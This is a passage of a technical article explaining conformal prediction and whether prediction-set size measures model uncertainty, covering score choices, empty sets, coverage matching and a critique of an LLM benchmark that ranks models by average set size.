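# Prediction-set size as a measure of model uncertainty

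## Prediction sets, coverage and average set size

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns the output of a predictive model into a set of candidate answers. The user chooses how often the sets may miss the correct answer, for example 10% of the time, and the method adjusts the sets to that rate. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onward, and researchers now apply it in healthcare, control systems and the evaluation of large language models. At the same miss rate, a model that spreads its probability over many answers generally needs larger sets than a model that concentrates it on one. Many researchers therefore treat set size as a measure of the model's uncertainty, and some rank models and tasks by average set size.

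The method starts from a probability for each possible answer. A classifier, such as a neural network that sorts photographs into K categories, computes one raw number z per category, and the softmax function converts these into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A language model can serve as a classifier in the same way on multiple-choice questions. Before producing each word or word fragment, the model computes a raw number (a logit) for every possible next one. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, gave LLaMA-13B questions with four options, took the logits of the letters A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs, and applied the softmax to those four alone. They did this with ten prompts per subject, each containing a different sample question,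 and averaged the results, because a language model's output depends heavily on the exact wording of the prompt. The softmax makes the four numbers add up to one, but they may not match how often the model is right.

People usually take only the most probable option, so a question on which the model splits 0.48 to 0.46 looks the same as one on which it gives 0.90 to a single option. In some uses the second most probable option also matters. Kumar and colleagues compare a prediction set to a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that remain plausible given a patient's symptoms. One could build such a list by adding options, most probable first, until their total probability passes 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that this would work if the probabilities were correct, but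 a neural network's probabilities are not guaranteed to be. Conformal prediction first checks them against labelled examples.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, does not change the trained model. It needs a calibration set of n labelled examples not used in training, and an error rate α, the share of misses the user allows. Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the recorded correct answer, and the target coverage is 1 − α. The procedure has four steps.

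1. Choose a conformal score, a number that is high when a candidate answer fits the model's output badly. The simplest choice is the LAC score (from "least ambiguous set-valued classifier"), which is one minus the probability that the model gives the candidate.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the n calibration examples.
3. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up. If the result is larger than n, no such score exists, and every option enters every set.
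4. For a new input, compute the score of each option and include every option that scores at or below the threshold.

The same procedure works with other scores. For example, the APS ("adaptive prediction sets") score adds up the probabilities of all answers ranked at or above the candidate.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has answered nine calibration questions with four options each, and the LAC scores of the correct answers, in increasing order, are 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.80. A score of 0.05 means the model gave the correct answer a probability of 95%, and a score of 0.80 means it gave only 20%. With α = 0.2, the rank is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.55. An option therefore enters the set if one minus its probability is at most 0.55, which means its probability is at least 0.45. With α = 0.1, the rank is 9, the threshold is 0.80,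 and the minimum probability falls to 0.20.

| Probabilities of the four options | Set size at α = 0.2 | Set size at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.04, 0.02 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | 0 | 4 |

At α = 0.2, the nearly even output, which is the least certain of the three, gets the smallest set. That set is empty because no option reaches 0.45. At α = 0.1, the same output gets the largest set, although the model and questions are the same in both columns. Whether set size rises with uncertainty therefore depends partly on the evaluator's choices, including the score and the treatment of empty sets.

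The LAC score can produce an empty set for the same reason that it keeps the average set size small. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) describes the trade-off between size and coverage with a loss of 1 for every option in the set and 1/λ whenever the set misses the correct answer. Adding an option with probability p adds 1 to the loss and lowers the expected penalty for a miss by p/λ, so the rule includes an option exactly when p is at least λ. With λ = 0.45, this rule reproduces the sets in the α = 0.2 column. It leaves out an option with probability 0.30 because including it would lower the expected penalty by only about 0.67. If the model's probabilities are correct, no other rule reaches the same coverage with a smaller average size. The rule achieves this partly by accepting low coverage on inputs where higher coverage would require adding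 options with low probability. Angelopoulos and Bates accordingly warn that the LAC score tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often, and that the procedure with the smallest average size is not necessarily the best.

### The coverage guarantee

The guarantee rests on a short argument about ranks. Take the nine calibration scores and add a tenth, the score of the correct answer to a new question. If the ten examples are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the ten positions from lowest to highest. The correct answer enters the set when its score is among the lowest eight, and the chance of that is 8/10. For n calibration examples with no tied scores, the same reasoning gives

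1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

Ties can push coverage above the upper limit, but the lower limit still holds. The argument also explains the n+1 in the threshold. With ten calibration scores and α = 0.2, the formula selects the ninth smallest score, and a new score falls at or below it with probability 9/11, or about 82%. The eighth smallest covers 80% of the calibration examples, but a new score falls at or below it with probability only 8/11, or about 73%.

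The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the sets would still reach the target coverage, but they would be random samples of the possible answers. A cruder procedure ignores the question and returns all four options with probability 0.9 and none otherwise, which gives 90% coverage and an average set size of 3.6. Coverage alone cannot distinguish a good model from a useless one, so evaluators look at set size.

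The exchangeability assumption holds when questions are drawn independently from one source or at random from a fixed pool, as when an evaluator randomly splits a benchmark into a calibration half and a test half. It fails when the evaluator calibrates on one kind of question and tests on another. When Kumar and colleagues set the threshold on high school computer science questions and applied it to business ethics, coverage was about 83% against a target of 90%. Deviations were smaller between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

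Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B have exactly 90% coverage. The same problem occurs on a small scale in the worked example. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the one-option set at α = 0.2 contains the right answer 90% of the time, the two-option set contains it 94% of the time, and the empty set never contains it.

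No method can fully fix this without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves this for inputs that vary continuously, so that no exact input ever recurs. Any procedure that guarantees 1 − α coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must include each possible answer with probability at least 1 − α at every input. This makes it as uninformative as the procedure that ignores the question. An evaluator can get a weaker guarantee, coverage within each group, by dividing the inputs into a few groups beforehand and computing a separate threshold for each, provided that each group has enough calibration examples.

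The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an evaluator usually has just one. For independent draws without ties, the long-run coverage from a particular set of nine examples at α = 0.2 follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution. Its mean is 0.8 and its standard deviation is about 0.12, and roughly one calibration set in five leads to coverage below 70%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples, which at α = 0.1 typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. Kumar and colleagues had as few as 50 per subject and averaged their results over 100 random splits. A threshold that happens to be too low reduces coverage and also makes the sets too small.

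### Average set size, accuracy and calibration error

The average set size is the mean number of answers per prediction set over a test set. For N test inputs x_1, …, x_N with prediction sets C(x_1), …, C(x_N), it is

average set size = (|C(x_1)| + … + |C(x_N)|) / N.

Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the option with the highest probability is correct. It depends only on the top option. Once the threshold is fixed, set size does not depend on which option is correct. Average set size can hide variation between inputs. In the worked example, the sizes 1, 2 and 0 average to one, the same as three confident single answers.

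Two different things go by the name of calibration. Computing the conformal threshold from the calibration set is one. Probability calibration is agreement between a model's stated probabilities and observed frequencies: among answers to which the model gives 70%, about 70% should be correct. The common summary of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error, which Naeini and colleagues proposed in 2015 and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) helped to make standard. As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) sets out, one sorts the N predictions into M equally wide bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the top answer. One then compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there and weights the gaps by the number of predictions |B_m| in the bin:

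expected calibration error = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 48 right, a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy. If it answers the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets 20 right, the gap for those is zero. The calibration error is the average gap weighted by the share of questions in each group, here 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or 6%. For LLaMA-13B, Kumar and colleagues measured errors ranging from 1% in high school biology to 7% in marketing.

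A low calibration error does not make a model accurate. If four answers are equally common, a model that gives each of them 25% on every question has no calibration error, even though its predictions don't help identify the correct answer. Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a two-answer case in which the predictions all lie very close to 0.5, although each input fully determines the correct answer. The measured error is almost zero with two bins but one half without bins.

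### From efficiency to uncertainty

Average set size was first used to evaluate conformal methods. Among methods with equal coverage, statisticians preferred the one with smaller sets, and they still call the expected size a method's "inefficiency". Set size is interpreted as uncertainty only for single inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates write that size indicates the model's certainty because sets grow "when the model is uncertain or the image is intrinsically hard", which are two quite different causes.

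Kumar and colleagues applied this reading to language models in 2023, and Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) made it the basis of a benchmark in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*. They objected that public leaderboards ignored uncertainty, even though two models can choose the same option with very different probabilities. Among other ways to estimate uncertainty, Bayesian methods and ensembles of models need a lot of computation, and measures computed directly from the probabilities are less reliable when those probabilities are badly calibrated. Conformal prediction needs little computation, works with any model that supplies scores, and comes with a theorem about coverage. Ye and colleagues call the resulting estimate of uncertainty rigorous, but this overstates the case because the theorem does not determine the size of a set.

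Zhang and Bates describe set size as a heuristic measure of uncertainty and supply part of the missing theory. They consider a model that receives extra information about each input, such as the fine detail missing from a low-resolution image. Average set size then falls by an amount between two measures of how informative the addition is, apart from terms for the model's errors and the limited calibration sample. This result supports comparing average sizes on one task with and without a piece of information, but it does not establish what an average of, say, 2.4 means by itself.

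Set size is also a coarse measure of uncertainty for single inputs. A four-option question allows only five sizes, from zero to four, and *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes that size may miss subtle differences in confidence when there are few classes. In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau and Zargarbashi (2026) found that set size at a single error rate lost information about which inputs were more uncertain, and that measures built from the full range of error rates often recovered it.

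The two causes that Angelopoulos and Bates mention are called ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Ambiguity is spread in the correct answer that remains however well one understands the input, as with a sentence that competent readers label differently. Ignorance is uncertainty that more data or a better model would remove, as with an anatomy question that a model with more medical training would answer. Researchers disagree about which of the two set size captures. In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) used artificial data to show that a single set of probabilities cannot separate them. They placed a test point midway between clusters of examples from different classes and moved the clusters closer together. Ignorance at that point fell because there was more data nearby,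 and ambiguity rose because the classes overlapped more, but the model's output remained an even split. Split conformal prediction with the LAC score uses only that output and a threshold shared by all inputs, so for any given threshold the set at that point has the same size whether the clusters are far apart or close together.

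## Building the sets so that their sizes can be compared

Average set size depends on the model's probabilities and on how the evaluator turns them into sets. The evaluator chooses a conformal score, a rule for options near the threshold, a treatment of empty sets, the list of options, an error rate and the number of calibration examples. Each choice can change the average while the model stays the same, and some change it by more than the usual difference between two models.

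### The conformal score

The score can change the average several times over. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues computed sets for nine classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, at an error rate of 10%. They compared LAC, a randomised form of APS, and their own variant of APS, which they named RAPS ("regularised adaptive prediction sets"). Coverage was 90% in every case, to within 0.1 percentage points. Four of the nine classifiers show the pattern:

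| Classifier | Accuracy | Average size, APS | Average size, RAPS | Average size, LAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 19.9 | 2.01 | 1.65 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 10.4 | 2.09 | 1.76 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 16.1 | 4.38 | 3.64 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 88.8 | 5.24 | 4.06 |

The ranking of the models by set size also depends on the method. ResNeXt-101, the most accurate model, has smaller sets than ResNet-18 under LAC and RAPS but larger ones under APS.

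*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) introduced the LAC score, which produces sets with a small average size but uneven coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues sorted the images by the rank that ResNet-152 gave to the correct category. LAC sets almost always contained the correct category when it ranked first, 81% of the time when it ranked second or third, 23% of the time at ranks four to six, and never at lower ranks. This follows partly from the sorting, since a set of the top three categories cannot contain the one ranked tenth. APS sets for the same images still had 68% coverage at ranks four to six and 55% at ranks 11 to 100, but they contained an average of 32 and 58 categories, respectively.

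Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, traced LAC's uneven coverage to its use of a single minimum probability for easy and hard inputs alike. They designed APS for a different goal, equal coverage at every input. If the probabilities are correct, the smallest set that covers a given input at least 90% of the time consists of the most probable options, taken in order until they add up to at least 90%. APS builds its sets this way but uses the calibration set to adjust the 90% threshold, for example to 93%. In a simulation with ten classes, sets built from a single minimum probability fell short of 90% coverage in the worst-covered region of inputs, even with the true probabilities. APS sets reached 90% there and were slightly larger. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that when the probabilities are correct,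 no sets with equal coverage at every input are smaller than APS sets. Because LAC and APS have different goals, the difference between their average set sizes does not show how certain the model is.

Real classifiers fall short of the ideal. With ResNet-152, APS sets of at most one category had 88% coverage, and sets of more than 100 had 97%. Angelopoulos and colleagues blame very small probabilities, which are mostly noise, so that the order of unlikely categories is close to random. When the correct category of some calibration images lies deep among them, the threshold has to be high enough to reach it, and then many uncertain images get dozens of categories. RAPS counters this with a penalty for low rank:

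RAPS score = APS score + λ · max(0, rank − k_reg)

The average set size depends on λ and k_reg, which the evaluator chooses. For ResNet-152, the average was 11.2 categories without a penalty, 6.9 with λ = 1 and k_reg = 50, and 2.1 with λ = 0.2 and k_reg = 1. With λ = 1 and k_reg = 5, no set exceeded five categories, so an image with six plausible categories could get a set of the same size as an image with hundreds.

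The penalty can also hide a model's weakness on some classes by keeping their sets small. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, tested 11 large pretrained vision models. For the less accurate ones, RAPS left some classes with low coverage because the penalty kept their sets from growing. The difference in average set size between two models also depended on the score. From CLIP to the more accurate MetaCLIP, average set size fell by a fifth with LAC, from 3.03 to 2.39, but barely changed with APS, from 9.50 to 9.43.

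### Randomisation and the inclusion rule

Two programs that both use APS can return different sets. Suppose a model gives the four options of a question the probabilities 0.970, 0.015, 0.012 and 0.003, and calibration sets the APS threshold at 0.995. The unrandomised APS scores are the running totals 0.970, 0.985, 0.997 and 1.000. A program that includes every option scoring at or below the threshold returns two options, while one that adds options until the running total reaches the threshold returns three. LAC would typically return one, because a second option would enter only if LAC's minimum probability were 0.015 or lower.

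Hagos and Lundström (2025), in *Performance of Conformal Prediction in Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty*, added classes until the total reached the threshold. On four image datasets, APS and RAPS covered the correct class more often than LAC and had larger sets. All three methods had the same coverage target on each dataset, so part of the extra size probably came from exceeding it.

Under either rule, a question on which the model gives one option 97% gets a large set. When the correct answer is ranked first, its unrandomised score equals its own probability, so a confident model that is usually right produces calibration scores close to one, and the threshold falls among them. In an image-classification example in *Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2022), the threshold at α = 0.1 was 0.999995. When the top option's probability is below such a threshold, improbable options can also enter the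 set. The rule that admits only scores at or below the threshold has the further defect that it can produce an empty set, as it does when the threshold is 0.995 and the model gives one option 0.999.

Romano and colleagues avoid this by counting only a random fraction of the candidate's own probability:

randomised APS score = (total probability of the options ranked above the candidate) + u · (probability of the candidate),

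where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each input. If the probabilities are correct, the scores of the correct answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the threshold at α = 0.1 is about 0.9 however confident the model is. In the example, the top option then enters when 0.970 × u is at most 0.9, which happens 93% of the time. The other options score at least 0.970 and stay out. The average size for such questions is 0.93, and coverage is 0.970 × 0.93, or 90%.

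Maneriker, Vadlamani and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction*, worked out how much a change of score alters the average. Their result rests on a simple count. Every set consists of the correct answer, if it is there, and some number of wrong options. With K options,

average set size = coverage + (K − 1) · q,

where q is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong option enters. At equal coverage, two scores therefore differ in average size by K − 1 times their difference in q. With four options, raising q from 5% to 30% adds three quarters of an option.

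Angelopoulos and colleagues consider randomisation unimportant in practice because it changes a set by at most one option. A change of one option matters little with 1,000 categories but is large with four. The one-option limit also assumes a fixed threshold, and leaving randomisation out of the calibration step raises the threshold. Randomised sets have a drawback for users, though. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) gives the example of a patient who would not want a diagnosis to depend on a random seed. An evaluator who needs only the average set size can remove the noise at the test stage by adding up each option's probability of entering the set, which comes to 0.93 in the example.

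### Empty sets

In the previous section's worked example, the three LAC sets at α = 0.2 had sizes 1, 2 and 0, an average of 1. Adding the most probable option to the empty set raises the average to 1.33, and adding all four options raises it to 2.33. Leaving the empty set out gives 1.5. Hagos and Lundström dropped inputs with empty sets when they compared set sizes with human labels, and so excluded inputs on which the model is especially uncertain.

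Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues fill each empty set with the most probable option. This removes the warning that an empty set gives, so they suggest reporting the top option's conformal p-value separately. Filling empty sets can raise coverage but never lower it. If the probabilities in the worked example are accurate, filling the empty set raises average coverage over the three inputs from 61% to 71%. Comparing filled and unfilled sets at the same α therefore means comparing them at different coverage levels.

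Empty sets are common when a model's accuracy exceeds the target coverage. A model that is right 99% of the time can reach 90% coverage only by leaving out some correct answers. Its average LAC set size can then fall to about 0.9, but no lower, because average size is never below coverage. If the evaluator fills the empty sets, nearly every set may have one option, and the average no longer shows which of two good models is better. Choosing a target coverage above every model's accuracy avoids both problems.

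### The options and the error rate

More options allow larger sets. If a randomly chosen wrong option enters the set 10% of the time and coverage is 90%, the average size is 1.2 with four options, 1.8 with ten and about 101 with 1,000. *From conformal to probabilistic prediction* (2014) lists the number of wrong options in the set as a separate measure. Dividing the average of that number by K − 1 gives q, the rate at which a randomly chosen wrong option enters the set. This adjusts for the number of options but not for how plausible they are.

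The wording of the options also affects set size. Suppose a model gives "car" a probability of 0.60, and when the evaluator splits this option into "car" and "automobile", the model gives each 0.30. If an option needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set, the set grows from one option to two, although the model is no less certain about the object. If the minimum is 0.45, the set becomes empty. Adding "none of the above" can also take probability from the other options, and it can enter sets itself. Rankings of language models by average set size, such as those in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, depend on these choices, so the options should be identical for all models. Any temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities, should also be identical.

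A lower error rate α requires larger sets, as *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) found for language models. The increase differs between models, so lowering α can change which model has the smaller sets. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average APS size of 32.4 for DenseNet-161 and 32.8 for VGG-16 at α = 0.1. At α = 0.05, the averages were 72.7 and 63.9. An evaluator should therefore fix α before seeing the sizes and use it for every model and dataset in the comparison. Hagos and Lundström instead chose the α that minimised the ratio of average size to coverage on each dataset. This gave 0.10 for one dataset and 0.05 for the other three, so their average sizes do not all correspond to the same target error rate.

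### Summaries over all error rates

Since one α gives only a snapshot, one can instead record the error rates at which each option drops out of the set. This is the option's conformal p-value. With n calibration examples,

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the option's score) / (n + 1),

and the option belongs to the set at every error rate below its p-value. The average of the set size over all error rates from 0 to 1 equals the sum of the p-values, which *From conformal to probabilistic prediction* already listed as a measure of efficiency in 2014.

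Chau and colleagues generalise this idea. They fill the empty sets, apply a penalty to the size of the set at each error rate, and average the penalty over all error rates. One choice of penalty is the number of options beyond the first. Another is the base-2 logarithm of the size, which gives less weight to each further option. A third is 1 if the set has more than one option and 0 otherwise. With the nine calibration scores of the earlier worked example, they give these values:

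| Probabilities | p-values | Average number of extra options | Average log₂ of size | Share of error rates with more than one option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

All three measures give the confident output the lowest uncertainty, but they give different rankings for a near tie between two options and a near tie between four. Averaging over error rates means the evaluator doesn't have to choose α, but they still have to choose how much weight to give each additional option.

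Chau and colleagues first tested these summaries on selective prediction, in which a system withholds its answer on the most uncertain inputs. Using four image datasets and LAC scores, they discarded the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining ones as the discarded share rose from 0 to 90%. The logarithmic summary beat set size at all three error rates they tried (1%, 5% and 10%), and its lead over the best of the three was 0.85 to 1.86 percentage points. The best error rate for set size varied by dataset. On Caltech-101 it was 1%, which gave an average accuracy of 96.0%, compared with 91.4% at 10%. ImageNet-V2 favored 10%, with an average accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 82.9% at 1%.

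The second test was to detect images from a different source than the training data. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was given a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. CIFAR-100 has different classes. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen CIFAR-100 image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image, so guessing gives 50%. The logarithmic summary scored 86.2%. Set size scored 82.8% at α = 0.01, 53.9% at α = 0.05 and exactly 50% at α = 0.1.

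The model's probabilities already contained much of what the summaries recover. One minus the highest probability, which needs no calibration set, scored 85.5% in the CIFAR-100 test and beat the logarithmic summary in selective prediction on one of the four datasets. When Chau and colleagues replaced LAC with APS or RAPS, this simple measure beat all their summaries in selective prediction for all seven combinations of dataset and model. In shift detection, some summaries still beat it on four of six benchmarks. The experiments support using more than one error rate, but they do not establish that conformal summaries measure uncertainty better than the probabilities themselves.

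### Sampling error

A published average comes from a limited sample of test questions and a threshold from a limited sample of calibration examples. Evaluators often repeat the procedure over many random splits and average the results. Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2024), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derived an exact formula instead. If k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ is the rank of the threshold, an option with score r enters the set when at most k − 1 of the n calibration scores lie below r. For independent examples this has probability

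P(option enters) = P(Binomial(n, F(r)) ≤ k − 1),

where F(r) is the long-run share of correct answers that score below r. Adding these probabilities over all options and averaging over inputs gives the expected size. For example, take an option whose score exceeds those of 90% of correct answers. At α = 0.2 it should stay out, but with nine calibration examples it enters 23% of the time. With 999 examples it practically never does. Dhillon and colleagues use the formula to compute an estimate and a high-probability interval from a single collection of data.

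The expected size is an average over all the calibration sets an evaluator might have drawn, so the average size obtained with any one of them can differ from it. In *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction*, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) define set stability as the variance of this average size across calibration sets. The variance falls as the calibration set grows. It is especially high for methods that adapt the threshold to each input's neighbourhood, since few calibration examples lie near any one input.

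On ImageNet, the average RAPS set size for ResNet-152 rises from 2.11 categories at 90% coverage to 4.40 at 95%, or nearly half a category per percentage point. At that rate, a coverage error of a third of a percentage point would produce a difference of 0.14 categories, the same as the difference between ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 at 90%. Coverage typically varies from one calibration set to the next by about one percentage point with 1,000 calibration examples, and by about four with 50. Angelopoulos and colleagues could detect such small differences because they used 20,000 calibration images and 100 random splits.

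An evaluator can estimate a confidence interval for the average set size by resampling both the calibration and test data. The evaluator draws calibration examples with replacement to compute a threshold, then draws test questions with replacement to compute the average set size, and repeats both steps about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate 95% interval. To compare two models, the evaluator uses the same draws for both and computes the interval for the difference. A standard error based only on the set sizes for the test questions is too small because it treats the threshold as fixed. The spread across random splits of one benchmark can't replace the interval either, because all the splits share the same questions.

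### When shorter sets are worse

Even a precisely measured reduction in size can be worthless. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two doctors who estimate how long patients take to recover. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years", which is right 60% of the time. Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and the rest "zero years". He is right 0.75 × 80% = 60% of the time, and his intervals average 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years. Bob scores better than Alice because his coverage is the same and his intervals are shorter on average, but a quarter of his patients get a useless answer, and the same patient might get a different answer on another day.

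The trick works with any conformal method. With probability 1 − p the procedure returns an empty set, and otherwise it returns a set with the higher coverage (1 − α)/p, so overall coverage stays at 1 − α. The average size shrinks if size per unit of coverage is lower at the higher level. For the doctors, this ratio falls from 4/0.6 = 6.67 years to 5/0.8 = 6.25. Min, Lu and colleagues applied the trick to ten regression tasks, after adding a bias to the data to imitate a badly specified model. The average interval became shorter in nine of them, mostly by less than 5%. The trick also made RAPS sets look better on seven of the ten efficiency measures that Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) had proposed in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*, so using a different average does not necessarily prevent the problem.

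The trick does not always work. If the RAPS sets for ResNet-152 went from 90% to 95% coverage, the average set size would rise from 2.11 to 0.947 × 4.40 = 4.17. Min, Lu and colleagues themselves prove that the trick fails when the conformal scores follow a Gaussian distribution. Some realistic cases where it works are enough for their argument against the assumption that smaller sets at valid coverage are always better.

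They propose checking interval stability, the variance of the set size across repeated runs of the method on the same input with the same calibration data. It is zero for any deterministic method and large for the trick. Randomised APS also has some variance, although it isn't deceptive. LAC passes the check even when many of its sets are empty, because the same inputs get empty sets every time, so an evaluator should also report the share of empty sets. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds the share of sets with exactly one answer. Such sets are often the most useful, and the average size doesn't show how many there are. For example, two sets of sizes 1 and 3 have the same average size as two sets of size 2, but only the first pair includes a definite answer.

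### Matching coverage

Average set sizes are comparable only at the same realised coverage, which is the share of test questions whose sets contain the correct answer. Using the same α does not ensure this, because inclusion rules, the filling of empty sets and chance in calibration all move realised coverage away from the target. Suppose model A's sets average 1.9 answers at 87% coverage and 2.3 at 91%, while model B's average 2.0 at 91%. Model B seems more certain when both are compared at 91%, but comparing 1.9 with 2.0 would favour model A.

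To match coverage, the evaluator first uses the same score, options, empty-set rule and calibration sample for every model, and measures realised coverage on the same test questions. If coverage differs between models, the evaluator adjusts each model's threshold until the sets contain the correct answer for the same share of questions, such as 90%, and then compares the average set sizes. Tied scores can make coverage jump past the common value. If it jumps from 88% with an average size of 1.9 to 92% with an average size of 2.1, an equal mixture of the two thresholds has 90% coverage and an average size of 2.0. Because this adjustment uses the test answers, the adjusted sets have no coverage guarantee and are useful only for the comparison. The resampling described above should repeat the adjustment in every draw.

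The evaluator should also settle on a procedure before looking at the set sizes on the test data. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) points out that picking the smallest of several valid sets can invalidate the coverage guarantee. Choosing the score and its settings on a separate portion of the data avoids this problem.

Sometimes no threshold reaches the common coverage. If a model's empty sets have been filled, its coverage cannot fall below its accuracy, so the common coverage has to be higher than that. When the candidates are answers that a language model has generated, the correct one may be missing. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, notes that if the correct answer is among the candidates for only 40% of questions, no threshold can give 90% coverage. The evaluator can then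 fix the set size and compare coverage instead. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) develops a method of this kind, in which the user limits the size of each set and the procedure estimates the resulting coverage.

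## Comparing models by average set size

Ye and colleagues began the practice of ranking language models by average set size with a benchmark published in 2024. They concluded that a more accurate model can have larger sets than a less accurate one, that a larger model can have larger sets than a smaller one from the same family, and that instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests, tends to enlarge the sets. The paper gives enough detail to check whether the first two conclusions depend on the evaluator's choices described above. Most of the examples behind them do depend on the conformal score or on the list of options.

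### The design of the benchmark

Ye and colleagues tested open models from nine families on five tasks with 10,000 questions each. The tasks are exam questions from 57 subjects (the MMLU dataset), reading comprehension (CosmosQA), choosing the most plausible continuation of a described event (HellaSwag), choosing a reply in a dialogue, and choosing a summary of a news article. The dialogue and summary questions originally had two options, so the researchers added two more, taken at random from other questions. They also added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question. These two options are never correct, but a model can assign them probability, so they can enter the prediction sets.

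Each prompt contained one to five solved examples, depending on the task. The error rate was set at 0.1. Half of each dataset was used for calibration and half for testing, and the most probable option was added to every empty set. Each published set size is an average over two scores, LAC and unrandomised APS, and three prompts with different amounts of instruction, to keep the results from depending on one score or one wording.

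Averaging also mixes sets with different coverage. For the eleven models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, LAC coverage over the five tasks was between 89.9% and 90.7%. APS coverage ranged from 90.1% to 95.2% and was highest for the most accurate model. Unrandomised APS exceeds its coverage target most for confident, accurate models, so including it in the average puts them at a disadvantage.

| Model | Accuracy | Size, LAC | Size, APS | Published average | Average without the two never-correct options |
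|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 1.64 | 2.70 | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 1.98 | 2.74 | 2.36 | 1.89 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 2.07 | 2.68 | 2.38 | 2.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 2.14 | 2.71 | 2.43 | 2.29 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 2.31 | 2.82 | 2.56 | 2.46 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 2.21 | 3.04 | 2.63 | 2.33 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 3.22 | 3.61 | 3.41 | 3.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 3.03 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 3.18 |
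| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 3.03 | 3.23 | 3.13 | 3.22 |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.57 | 3.74 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 3.75 | 3.74 | 3.75 | 3.76 |

Over all five tasks, the published average set size ranks the models almost exactly by accuracy. The only exception is InternLM-7B, which is seventh in accuracy but ninth in set size. Under APS, the four leading models have nearly the same average set size, between 2.68 and 2.74, although their accuracy ranges from 64% to 74%.

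### A combined score

The first version of the paper also ranked the models by "uncertainty-aware accuracy", or UAcc:

UAcc = (accuracy / average set size) × √K,

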